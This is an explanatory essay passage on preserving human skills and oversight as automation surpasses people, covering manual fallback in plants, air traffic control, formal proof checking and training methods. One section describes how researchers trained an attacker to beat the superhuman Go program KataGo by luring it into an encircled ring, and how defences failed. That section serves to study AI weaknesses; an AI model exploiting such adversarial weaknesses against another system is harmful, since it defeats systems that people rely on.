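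In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* with partners from five other countries. They warn that plant staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. They also say that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

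Newer advice is for much longer interruptions. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA told critical infrastructure operators in May 2026 to prepare to run for weeks to months while cut off from other networks, and to practise switching to manual work in case that isolation fails. In July, ASD's ACSC (2026) advised operators to keep a paper copy of their isolation plan and to periodically test isolating all vital systems. Testing only one system can miss its dependence on another, such as a shared clock or login service.

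CISA's advice is voluntary, but *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), by the US law firm Crowell & Moring, argues that companies will find the advice hard to ignore after an incident and that it may come up in lawsuits and insurance disputes.

### What manual work requires

A company can keep its people proficient and still have too few of them to run by hand. For example, a utility that controls 60 substations from one room would need about 300 employees to keep one person at each substation day and night, because covering shifts, weekends and holidays takes about five people per post. Staffing only the 10 substations that supply hospitals and waterworks would take about 50. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre advises operators to identify their critical customers in advance and decide how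 much service those customers need.

A successful manual takeover is also worth less when output is lower. Suppose a factory loses $1 million for each day it stands still. If people can run it at 60 per cent of normal output, they save $600,000 a day, or $400,000 after paying $200,000 for extra labour. An employer who assumed that manual work would restore full output at the same labour cost would put the benefit at $800,000, twice the actual figure.

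A more basic problem is that people may rely on the same false data as the machine. The Ukrainian operators could see that something was wrong because cursors were moving across their screens by themselves. If an attacker left the screens showing normal readings, operators would have much less reason to take over. In the airline example, suppose half of the failures that disable both systems also feed the pilots false readings they can't detect, and practice makes no difference in those cases. Pilots could then use their practice in only 0.59 failures a year, and its value would drop from $164 million to about $89 million.

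Besides practice, an operator needs a source of information separate from the automation. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses. A mechanical gauge on a pipe keeps working when the network is down, and an attacker can't change it remotely. But it helps only if the company has kept it and someone is close enough to read it.

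A machine can also provide the independent source. The drone navigation system that the US Navy tested in 2026 uses computer vision to follow a ship's movement, according to Seapower Magazine, so jamming satellite signals wouldn't disable it. If an organisation knows which failure to prepare for, a different kind of machine may be a cheaper backup than a practised crew. Keeping a crew in practice is easier to justify when nobody can predict what will fail, as long as the crew can still find out what is happening and has working equipment to control.

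## Whether people can usefully take over from far better machines

Crews in Ukraine could restore power by hand because a person can close a switch at a substation. Some machines do work that no person could do, however much they practised, so an employer would waste money on having people practise it. People may still be able to take control of these machines in other ways.

So far, "takeover" has meant a person doing the automation's task. When the machine is far better than any person, it can mean four different things: doing the task, finding the error, stopping the system or choosing a different goal. The table applies each of these to a computer that keeps aircraft apart over a busy region.

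| Meaning of takeover | Example | What the person needs | Effect of a far better machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Directing every aircraft | Enough skill and speed for the job | May make it impossible |
| Finding the error | Noticing that two aircraft are on crossing paths | A way to recognise a wrong result | Makes errors rarer and often subtler, though some stay obvious |
| Stopping the system | Closing the region to new traffic | Judgement about when to stop, and somewhere for the aircraft to go | Little direct effect, but stopping may cost more |
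| Choosing a different goal | Accepting more delay to spare a town from noise | A view of what matters, and sound information about the options | Little direct effect, but people may depend on the machine for the information |

### Tasks that no person can do

The X-29, an experimental American jet that first flew in 1984, was so unstable that its computers had to correct its flight path 40 times a second. No pilot could have reacted fast enough to keep it in the air, according to Time's *Winging It Backwards*. The computers would have made 28 corrections in 0.7 seconds, the fastest average response time in the driving studies. A NASA historian told CNN that if all three flight computers had failed together, the aircraft would have broken up before the pilot could eject.

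Practice at steadying the X-29 by hand would therefore have been worthless. The designers instead gave each of the three digital computers an analogue backup, according to NASA. But the pilot still had plenty to decide. On the first flight, Chuck Sewell stayed at 15,000 feet for nearly an hour and kept to a fairly slow 270 miles an hour. He could presumably have cut the flight short, as long as the computers kept running until he landed.

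Air traffic control is a less clear case, because controllers do the job today and would lose the ability only as traffic grew. *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) tested this in a simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center. Nine people each worked twelve 30-minute runs with about 30, 60 or 90 aircraft in their airspace at any moment, or one, two and three times the traffic at the time of the study. Four were retired controllers with more than 20 years' experience, and most of the others were recent aviation graduates.

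Their only job was to resolve conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close together. In some runs they worked out the solutions themselves, and in others the computer suggested solutions they could accept, change or reject. Homola also ran the same traffic with the computer resolving every conflict alone. The table shows how often two aircraft came within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

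| Aircraft at a time | Violations per run, people alone | People with the computer's suggestions | Computer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 60 | 1.81 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 28.19 | 4.13 | 3.50 |

People working alone did almost perfectly in ordinary traffic, but at three times that level they allowed nearly one violation a minute. One of the retired controllers gave up during both unaided runs at triple traffic, so the averages exclude that person. People with the computer's suggestions did about as well as the computer alone. The small differences between these two results mean little, because Homola ran the computer alone only twice at each traffic level.

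Homola did not make the automation fail during a run, and a real failure could go worse than these runs did. The computer always pointed out the conflicts, even when people had to resolve them, and a failure might remove that help too. People who had been watching the computer work might also have lost track of the traffic. In an experiment that staged failures, described by General Aviation News (2009), controllers with more automation knew less about the traffic and were slower to detect a second failure, although the researcher had expected the first to make them more cautious.

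Air traffic controllers may still be able to take over part of the work. In *Human/automation response strategies in tactical conflict situations*, Homola, Prevot and colleagues (2009) gave people sudden conflicts between aircraft at two and three times normal traffic while automation handled the routine work. When a second automated system issued an emergency turn, people tended to add manoeuvres, often moving the other aircraft too. Without that system, they usually gave one instruction to one aircraft. An extra manoeuvre can widen the gap between two aircraft, but in crowded airspace it can also create a new conflict.

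Controllers could also reduce the traffic until they can handle it. Suppose the automation fails with 90 aircraft in the region, neighbouring regions stop sending more, and the 90 leave at a steady rate over 15 minutes. After ten minutes 30 remain, a number people can manage almost perfectly. At the violation rates in Homola's simulation, two or three pairs would come too close in the meantime. If the neighbouring regions had room to hold the traffic, ordinary controlling skill would be worth keeping, even though nobody could direct 90 aircraft for long.

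### Correcting a better judge

A person who can't do the task might still catch the machine's mistakes, but the objection is that a weaker judge's corrections make the results worse. Suppose a machine answers 990 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 900 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 108 questions, and the machine is right on 99 of those.

| Arrangement | Correct answers out of 1,000 |
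|---|---|
| Machine alone | 990 |
| Person overrules the machine at every disagreement | 900 |
| Person overrules only when sure, fixing 5 errors and causing 10 | 985 |
| Person flags every disagreement, and a thorough recheck settles it | 999 |

If a person overrules the machine whenever they disagree, accuracy falls to the person's own level. But their disagreement is useful, because 9 of the machine's 10 errors are among the 108 questions on which the two disagree. An organisation could recheck those with a measurement or a different method and leave the other 892 alone. This works less well if people and machines find the same questions hard, because they would then make the same mistakes and disagreement would not reveal them.

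Experiments with earlier AI systems mostly found the loss that this arithmetic predicts. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that people and AI together scored on average 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to outperform both when the person was the stronger partner.

That average is now mainly of historical interest because, as Margondai and colleagues point out, most of the experiments predate the leading language models and many used simple classifiers. The results also varied greatly, and about 98 per cent of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular arrangement.

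In a randomised trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2024, fifty doctors worked through diagnostic cases with or without access to GPT-4, a language model. The two groups scored about the same, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Perhaps the doctors with access gained little because they could not tell when to defer to it.

Even experts can have trouble telling whether they or a newer model is right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that specialists wrote to be very hard for AI. The model's answers had been marked wrong in 98 cases. The paper attributed 86 of these to faults in the test itself, 4 to the grading and only 8 to the model. Without the faulty questions, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47 to 79 per cent. Some faulty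 questions may have had no right answer, so the model did not necessarily beat the specialist on all 86.

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of them at an average cost of less than $3 each. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers all matched the corrected versions.

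If the experts had been able to overrule Astra, they would have replaced right answers with wrong ones. Instead, they treated the disagreements as a reason to look again and found their own mistakes. But when Astra and an expert agreed, nobody had the same reason to recheck the answer, so an error they shared could have gone unnoticed.

People could still catch some errors by other AI systems in the same test. Two weaker systems, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, applied five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional problem, a mistake an expert would probably spot. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, once used starting values from a related paper instead of those in the question. A careful reader could have caught that by comparing the solution with the question, without doing the calculation.

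### Obvious mistakes by superhuman Go programs

The clearest example of a far better machine making a mistake obvious to people comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although amateurs could beat the attacker easily.

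The attacker's best-known method is to lure KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. People can learn the method too. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, without computer help during play.

Engineers have found the weakness hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on positions people constructed to show the problem, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all the defended programs. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were further variations on the ring.

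These results are good evidence against the claim that a weaker judge can only do harm. A person who would lose almost every ordinary game against KataGo could still improve its results by watching it play and overruling it only to save a ring in danger. But the person has to know which mistake to look for, and a computer search found this one first. Such rings seldom arise unless an opponent is trying to create them, so the person would help much less in normal play.

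The mistake is also easy to confirm in Go, because the rules determine whether the stones are lost. A doctor who thinks an AI has made an obvious diagnostic error may have no such test. The physicists in Chandra's study were also confident of their solutions until they rechecked them.

### Checking a proof without being able to find it

A person can be sure a mathematical proof is correct without being able to find it or even follow it. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow and a long-standing conjecture about percolation. Both solutions came with formal proofs, which spell out every step in a language a computer can check.

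Lean is one program that checks such proofs. Its small core accepts a step only if it follows from fixed logical rules. The core needs no mathematical insight, so it can check the work of an AI that is much better at mathematics than the people using Lean. They have to trust the core, but they don't have to judge whether the argument is convincing.

They do have to know what the computer has proved. The percolation conjecture concerns an infinite grid in which each link between neighbouring points is open with probability *p*. Below a critical value of *p*, the open links form only finite clusters, and above it an infinite cluster appears. The conjecture is that there is no infinite cluster exactly at the critical value, for grids of any dimension from two up.

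Suppose someone writing this conjecture in Lean mistakenly defines the critical value as the lowest *p* at which a point's chance of belonging to an infinite cluster is greater than 1. No *p* qualifies, because a chance can't be greater than 1, and Lean's standard mathematical library assigns the value 0 in such cases. At *p* = 0 every link is closed, so there are no infinite clusters and the conjecture as written is trivial. Lean would correctly accept a proof of a few lines, but the real problem would remain open.

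Someone therefore has to check the definitions, the final statement and the list of unproved assumptions, which Lean can print. This takes real knowledge of the subject, but much less than finding the proof would. A mathematician could also test the definitions on cases with known answers. For a flat square grid, the critical value is one half, so a definition that gives 0 must be wrong. Such checking is a skill that needs practice, and Gan and Gan's proposal of a tested minimum for reviewers could apply to it.

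Most work is much harder to specify exactly. A programmer can prove that software never divides by zero, but nobody can completely define what its customers want. Chandra and colleagues had trouble even with the physics problems. They made the answers numerical so that they could grade them automatically, then discovered that two of the questions did not fully specify their conventions. Margondai and colleagues expect people's work to shift towards specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing machines. They find support for this in experiments but hardly any yet in employment data.

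### Stopping the system and choosing its goals

Stopping a machine takes less skill at its task than replacing it does, just as a patient can refuse an operation without knowing how to perform it. The person needs a good reason to stop the machine, the authority to do so and a workable alternative. They can still misjudge the situation. At Three Mile Island, operators cut back the emergency cooling water because they wrongly believed the reactor's cooling system was too full.

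The alternative may be a safe state, a simpler machine or slower manual work like Norsk Hydro's paper orders. This fallback tends to get worse as people depend more on the machine. Suppose a region whose controllers can manage 30 aircraft installs a computer that can manage 90. At first the controllers can switch it off with little disruption. Once airlines have built their timetables around 90 aircraft, switching it off means cancelling or delaying two flights out of three, and managers will be reluctant to do that on suspicion alone. To keep the option usable, the region would have to limit its growth or maintain spare capacity elsewhere, because more practice for controllers would not be enough.

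Choosing a different goal depends even less on being good at the task. The program in Homola's simulation tried turning an aircraft before changing its altitude. When an arriving or departing aircraft was in conflict with one passing through, the program usually moved the one passing through. Its designers chose these priorities, and a regulator who couldn't keep 90 aircraft apart could still change them to favour fuel savings or quieter towns. The computer may be far better at finding the quickest route, but that doesn't determine how much delay to accept for a quieter night.

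People may also choose goals better than machines do, though this is a separate argument and could stop being true. Chandra and colleagues say that current AI agents still need physicists to set directions. When asked for new research problems, the agents concentrated on details that people might find uninteresting, and they were poor at switching from a problem that was too hard to an easier one of similar interest. The researchers base this on experience, not measurements, and make no prediction about future systems. A town would still have a claim to decide how much noise it will accept even if a machine became better at predicting what residents would later say they preferred.

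The strongest objection is that people can't choose well if everything they know about the options comes from the machine. If the computer reports that every quieter route adds 20 minutes, the regulator needs someone who can question that, perhaps by asking for a simulation of a route the computer didn't propose. Gan and Gan cite work by Mitchell and colleagues (2026) on how the design of AI agents and support from organisations could maintain the mental abilities people need to oversee those agents. The need to question the machine is a reason to preserve some knowledge of a task even when nobody will do it by hand again. That knowledge is an understanding of the options and their consequences, and it may require quite different training from operating the controls.

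### The dispute over leaving decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much people should leave to AI that far surpasses them. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought humanity would hand authority to such systems and in many cases should. Supporters compare this with driving, arguing that people have little reason to keep driving once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer.

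Mills also quoted remarks from February by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought people would want to leave some decisions to AI when lives or safety were at stake. But Amodei had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

Two of Anthropic's rivals defended human control without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future," and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

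Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He thought the Axios report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since they were building much the same products. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Axios stood by its report.

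The two sides seem to agree on more than the argument suggests. Amodei's examples are about who does the task, while Wang and Altman discussed who chooses society's goals. The comparison with driving supports handing over only the task, because crash statistics can show which driver is safer but not which destination to choose. Amodei also said that companies may need to slow or stop some uses of AI, such as when AI helps build its successors without adequate human supervision.

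His distinction doesn't settle every case. Mills points to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on their judgment of what to reward in people. Amodei added that this judgment could derive from human values, but someone would still have to choose goals by deciding whose values count and how much.

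Many life-critical decisions also combine a technical task with a choice of goals. When a hospital has one intensive-care bed and two patients, an AI might be much better than any doctor at predicting whether each patient would survive without the bed. That prediction doesn't settle whether to favour the patient with the better chance, the younger one or the one who arrived first. If the AI only ranks the patients, the staff can't tell how much of the ranking is prediction and how much is someone's view of what is fair. If it instead reports each patient's chances, the hospital can leave the prediction to the machine and apply its own rule.

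## Choosing which skills to keep and how to maintain them

A hospital that leaves survival predictions to an AI still has to decide whether its doctors should also be able to make them. It faces the same decision for hundreds of other tasks, and the answer can differ between two tasks in the same job. Training departments already have ways of sorting tasks one by one, although most were meant for planning courses when no machine could do the work.

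### Ranking tasks for training

The Department of Energy's *Table-Top Job Analysis* (1994), a handbook for US nuclear sites that the department still lists as current, describes a three-day workshop. Experienced workers and a supervisor list everything a job involves, which can come to 50 to 200 tasks. They then put each task in one of four groups:

- *No train*: frequent, easy tasks in which mistakes are unlikely and do little harm. People learn these on the job.
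- *Train*: tasks that need only one course, because related work keeps people proficient.
- *Pre-train*: extremely rare tasks that leave time for training beforehand, such as a job that comes up every three years.
- *Overtrain*: tasks, usually rare, that are critical to safety and need frequent practice.

In a companion handbook, the Department of Energy (1994) describes a version for larger workforces. Workers rate each task's difficulty, importance and frequency in a questionnaire, and a decision tree turns the average ratings into a recommendation. Difficulty and importance normally count for more than frequency, so a task isn't dropped from training just because it is rare.

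Both versions may miss tasks that a machine has taken over, because workers describe the job they do now. The Department of Energy warns that a workshop can overlook a critical task that comes up only every three years, and advises checking the list against written procedures. The same check could catch automated tasks if someone has kept the procedures for doing them by hand.

The NRC ranks much narrower skills. Its *Knowledge and Abilities Catalog for Nuclear Power Plant Operators* (2021) lists many worth examining even for the AP1000, a reactor that can cool itself for three days without operators. Each item has an average importance rating from 1 (insignificant) to 5 (essential), and licensing examiners generally leave out anything below 2.5. The catalogue gives 4.0 to knowing how a fault in the system that triggers emergency equipment would affect the reactor's water supply, and 2.0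 to knowing the effect of a fault in the pipe heating. It also lists monitoring an automatic system separately from operating it by hand, and covers when to stop the passive cooling, a decision much like the one operators got wrong at Three Mile Island.

Rankings go out of date as equipment changes. The NRC re-rated plant systems and emergencies in the third revision of its catalogue for boiling-water reactors.

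These ratings don't measure whether a person using the skill could do any good. Practising braking for a sudden obstacle is wasted if the car brakes by itself before a distracted driver can look up, even though a driver might reasonably put the skill under "overtrain" because it is important, difficult and rarely needed.

### A protocol for deciding what to automate

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a method that does consider the machine. They work at the AI research lab of Santander, a Spanish bank, and designed the method for financial services. An analyst answers a set of questions about a role and calculates four risks of automating it, each from 0 to 1. The role then goes through a series of tests, and the first one it fails decides the outcome.

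| Test | Automate only if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Automation saves at least 15% | Keep the human role |
| Loss of expertise that is hard to write down | Risk is below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Loss of resilience | Risk is below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Regulation | Risk is below 0.70 | AI does the work and a person supervises |
| Trust of customers and staff | Risk is below 0.70 | AI assists and a person decides |
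| Weighted average of the four risks | Average is below 0.60 | AI does the work and a person supervises |

The expertise risk, for example, is

0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

where codifiability is how much of the judgement someone could write down as rules. Typing in invoices scores 0.00 and passes every test. Senior staff who approve major software designs score 0.80, because most cases are exceptions, the work takes ten years' experience and only a few people can do it. The bank would keep that role, although automating it would halve the cost in the example.

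The weights come from discussions inside the lab. A study comparing the scores with past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet. One of the scoring rules seems to be reversed. A role gets a lower resilience risk if the people in it detect new kinds of threat, although losing those people would seem to make the bank more fragile. A role that scores 0.82 if its people don't detect new threats would score about 0.65 if they do, and would pass the test.

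Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also add up decisions across a whole process. They warn when machines do at least 80 per cent of the work, measured by time, unless regulation requires a person at any step. In their five-step loan application example, automating every step triggers the warning, but a legally required supervisor at one step cancels it. That supervisor may know nothing about the other four steps, so the exception is hard to justify as protection against an outage.

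The protocol's main limitation here is that it scores whole roles. A role can combine one skill worth keeping with ten that aren't, and an employer who keeps the role may still let the important skill fade.

### Five questions to ask about each skill

The evidence from aircraft, plants, cars and computer networks suggests five questions that the older rankings mostly leave out.

- How soon must someone act?
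- Can the system reach a safe state without a person?
- Would a person fail for different reasons than the machine?
- How long does relearning take?
- Does the skill support other judgements, such as checking the machine or choosing its goals?

Regular practice is most valuable when relearning a skill would take longer than an emergency allows. If there is time to relearn, training just before the task is cheaper. If even well-practiced people couldn't act in time, the money should go to an engineered fallback. A skill can be worth keeping even if nobody will use it by hand again.

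The table applies the questions to five skills. An asterisk marks an answer that is the author's reasoning, and so are all the verdicts.

| Skill | Time to act | Safe state without a person? | Different failures? | Relearning | Supports other judgements? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-flying an airliner | Seconds to minutes | No | Often | Quick, but too slow in an emergency | Yes, planning the descent* | Practise regularly |
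| Emergency braking in a car that drives itself | A few seconds | Usually | Yes, but too late* | Too slow to matter* | Little* | Leave it to the car |
| Starting up a plant | Hours or more | Yes, it can stay shut down | Sometimes* | Days* | Yes, understanding the process | Train just before each start-up |
| Reading a scan unaided | Minutes to days* | Usually, by waiting* | Partly* | Unknown | Yes, checking the software* | Keep widely and test |
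| Long division | Rarely urgent* | Yes, another calculator* | Hardly matters* | An hour or so* | Some, for learners* | Teach once |

Hand-flying is the skill that most clearly needs regular practice, because an airliner can't stop in midair while its crew works out a problem. The crew of Air France 447 had less than five minutes between the autopilot disconnecting and the crash. Practice should include working out what has failed, since the pilots in Casner's study did this worse than they handled the controls. If airliners could one day land themselves after nearly any failure, regular practice would no longer be justified.

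The conclusion about braking applies only to cars designed to handle emergency stops without relying on the driver, which excludes Level 2 systems. Most owners of more automated cars still drive by hand part of the time, so they need the skill too.

Starting up a plant is a "pre-train" task because the plant can stay shut down until its crew has rehearsed. This is true even after an unexpected shutdown, since the owner decides when to restart. But the crew needs to understand the process all year round, because a danger like the one at Longford can develop during normal operation.

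Reading scans is the least certain case. The closest evidence is the Polish colonoscopy study, which covered live examinations rather than scans and couldn't establish why unaided detection fell. Software outages are a weaker reason to keep the skill, because many scans can wait until the software is back, though one for a suspected stroke can't. The stronger reason is that a doctor who can't find a tumour unaided will struggle to notice when the software has missed one. If trials showed that a second, independent program caught those misses as well as doctors do, hospitals would need far fewer doctors who can read scans unaided.

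Adults lose little by forgetting long division, because a second calculator is a better backup than someone who is out of practice. But they still need to know how to estimate. Someone who types 48,120 ÷ 12 instead of 4,812 ÷ 12 gets 4,010, and should notice that the answer ought to be near 400. Learning long division may help children learn to estimate, but that isn't a reason for adults to keep practising it.

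### Manual work and simulators

The most realistic way to maintain a skill is to switch the automation off for some of the real work. The employer then gives up some speed and accuracy, and on a dangerous system the practice can cause accidents.

Suppose pilots in the imaginary country with 1 million flights a year hand-fly one flight in 20 for practice, and this adds one crash per million practice flights, or 0.05 crashes a year. If the automation fails ten times a year, the practice prevents 1.5 crashes a year, so the added danger hardly matters. If it fails only once in ten years, the practice prevents 0.015 crashes a year and causes more than three times as many. Live practice is therefore safest when a mistake does no immediate harm, as with star sights, or when the automation can take back control.

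The Department of Energy recommends simulators for tasks that are hazardous to practise on the job or rarely come up there. It also favours them when people must diagnose problems under stress or work as a team. Gan and Gan cite evidence from medical education that simulation with deliberate practice can teach specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They caution that exercises may not cover the full range of cases people meet in routine work.

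Using a light-aircraft simulator costs less than flying the aircraft. Embry-Riddle, a US aeronautical university, publishes its hourly rates, and the FAA's *Labor Cost Factors* gives the cost of whole courses.

| Training | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cessna 172 light aircraft, with instructor | $287.90 an hour | Embry-Riddle (2025) |
| Cessna 172 simulator, with instructor | $169 an hour | Embry-Riddle |
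| Regional-jet simulators, with instructor | $435 to $645 an hour | Embry-Riddle |
| Keeping one crew member current on a private or business jet | $24,627 on average (2018 dollars) | FAA |
| Qualifying a pilot on a new type of airliner | $40,000 to $50,000 (2019) | FAA |

Training in the Cessna simulator costs about 41 per cent less than in the aircraft. The instructor costs $83 an hour in the aircraft and presumably much the same in the simulator, where that fee would be about half the price. AVweb's *Survey* of flight training shows a bigger gap for the equipment alone, with a median of $180 an hour to rent a training aircraft and roughly $20 to $75 for a simulator.

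Giving 1,000 pilots four extra simulator hours a year, two pilots at a time, at $645 an hour, would cost an airline about $1.3 million a year, plus the pilots' wages. A full-motion airliner simulator would probably cost more. Airline pilots already have one to three days of recurrent training twice a year, according to the FAA, so replacing a familiar exercise with an unfamiliar fault might cost almost nothing.

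### Practising alongside the machine

People can also practise while the automation is running. A doctor could record a judgement on a scan before seeing the software's answer. Gan and Gan cite research in which even experts followed an aid's wrong advice, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Hiding the answer until the doctor has recorded a judgement keeps that judgement independent. Doing this for 6 of 60 scans a day, at two extra minutes each, would take 12 minutes. Once the correct diagnoses were known, the hospital could also use these judgements to track the doctor's unaided skill. It would take a trial to find out whether this is enough practice to preserve the skill for years.

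Another option is assistance that leaves people room to learn. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in a driving simulator in *Proximal State Nudging*. Ordinary shared control blends the driver's steering and pedal inputs with those of an expert program, which can leave drivers unsure whether they or the program did well. Their method estimates how much help would improve the driver's performance in each situation. A large improvement suggests the driver has something to learn there, so the software steers towards such situations while still trying to complete the task safely.

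The general method also reduces the program's help in those situations. If the program normally has a share α of the control, and the situation has a learning value φ between 0 and 1, the program's share falls to α(1 − φ). For example, if α is 0.8 and φ is 0.5, its share falls from 80 to 40 per cent.

Sixty people, mostly university students, took part, half in a racing task and half in parallel parking. In each task, ten practised with the new method, ten with ordinary shared control and ten without help. Everyone drove unaided before and after practising, so the researchers could measure what each person had learned.

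In racing, people who practised with the new method improved their unaided lap time about five times as much as those who practised with ordinary shared control. People who practised without help improved their lap times significantly more than the new-method group, but the new-method group had roughly half as many collisions during practice and learned to drive more smoothly and more like an expert. In parking, the new method produced up to seven times the improvement of ordinary shared control, mainly when drivers started from an unfamiliar angle. It also led to fewer collisions than unaided practice, though ordinary shared control led to the fewest.

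These results are promising for a method that might make live practice less dangerous, but seven times a tiny improvement can still be small. Srivastava and colleagues also studied beginners for about an hour and didn't test them again later, so the experiment is evidence about learning a skill. It doesn't show that the method would stop an expert's skill from fading over several years.

### A small group of experts

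An employer can also keep a small group highly proficient instead of everyone. At the FAA's business-jet figure, keeping 1,000 people current would cost about $25 million, compared with about $2.5 million for 100. The smaller group may also be more skilled, because each member would get more practice. If 100 difficult cases a year are spread over 1,000 people, each person handles one every ten years on average, compared with one a year if they are spread over 100.

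A shared group of experts can be too small when many systems fail at once. If it takes five people to cover one post day and night, 100 experts provide only 20 on duty at a time. They could help four sites that need five people each, but not 50 sites disabled by the same faulty update. Waymo's remote advisers had this problem during the San Francisco power cut.

Enlarging the group later can require more training than the number of new people suggests. In an FAA example, an airline with 2,000 pilots hires 40 more. Existing pilots move up to more senior positions and the newcomers start at the bottom, so the airline needs 60 training sessions if it flies one type of aircraft and 180 if it flies four. Losing experts also does more harm when there are few of them. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues count concentrated knowledge as a risk, but it adds only about 0.03 to a role's expertise score, which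 seems small if one retirement could remove the skill.

Experts can also be too far away to help. Pilots have to keep their hand-flying skills because no specialist can board an airliner in flight. A travelling crew could help start up a plant, and a specialist elsewhere could read a scan if the network still worked, but someone on site has to know when to call. The operators at Longford had time to phone an engineer but did not realise they needed one. A small expert group therefore works only if everyone else knows enough to recognise trouble and has time to wait for help.
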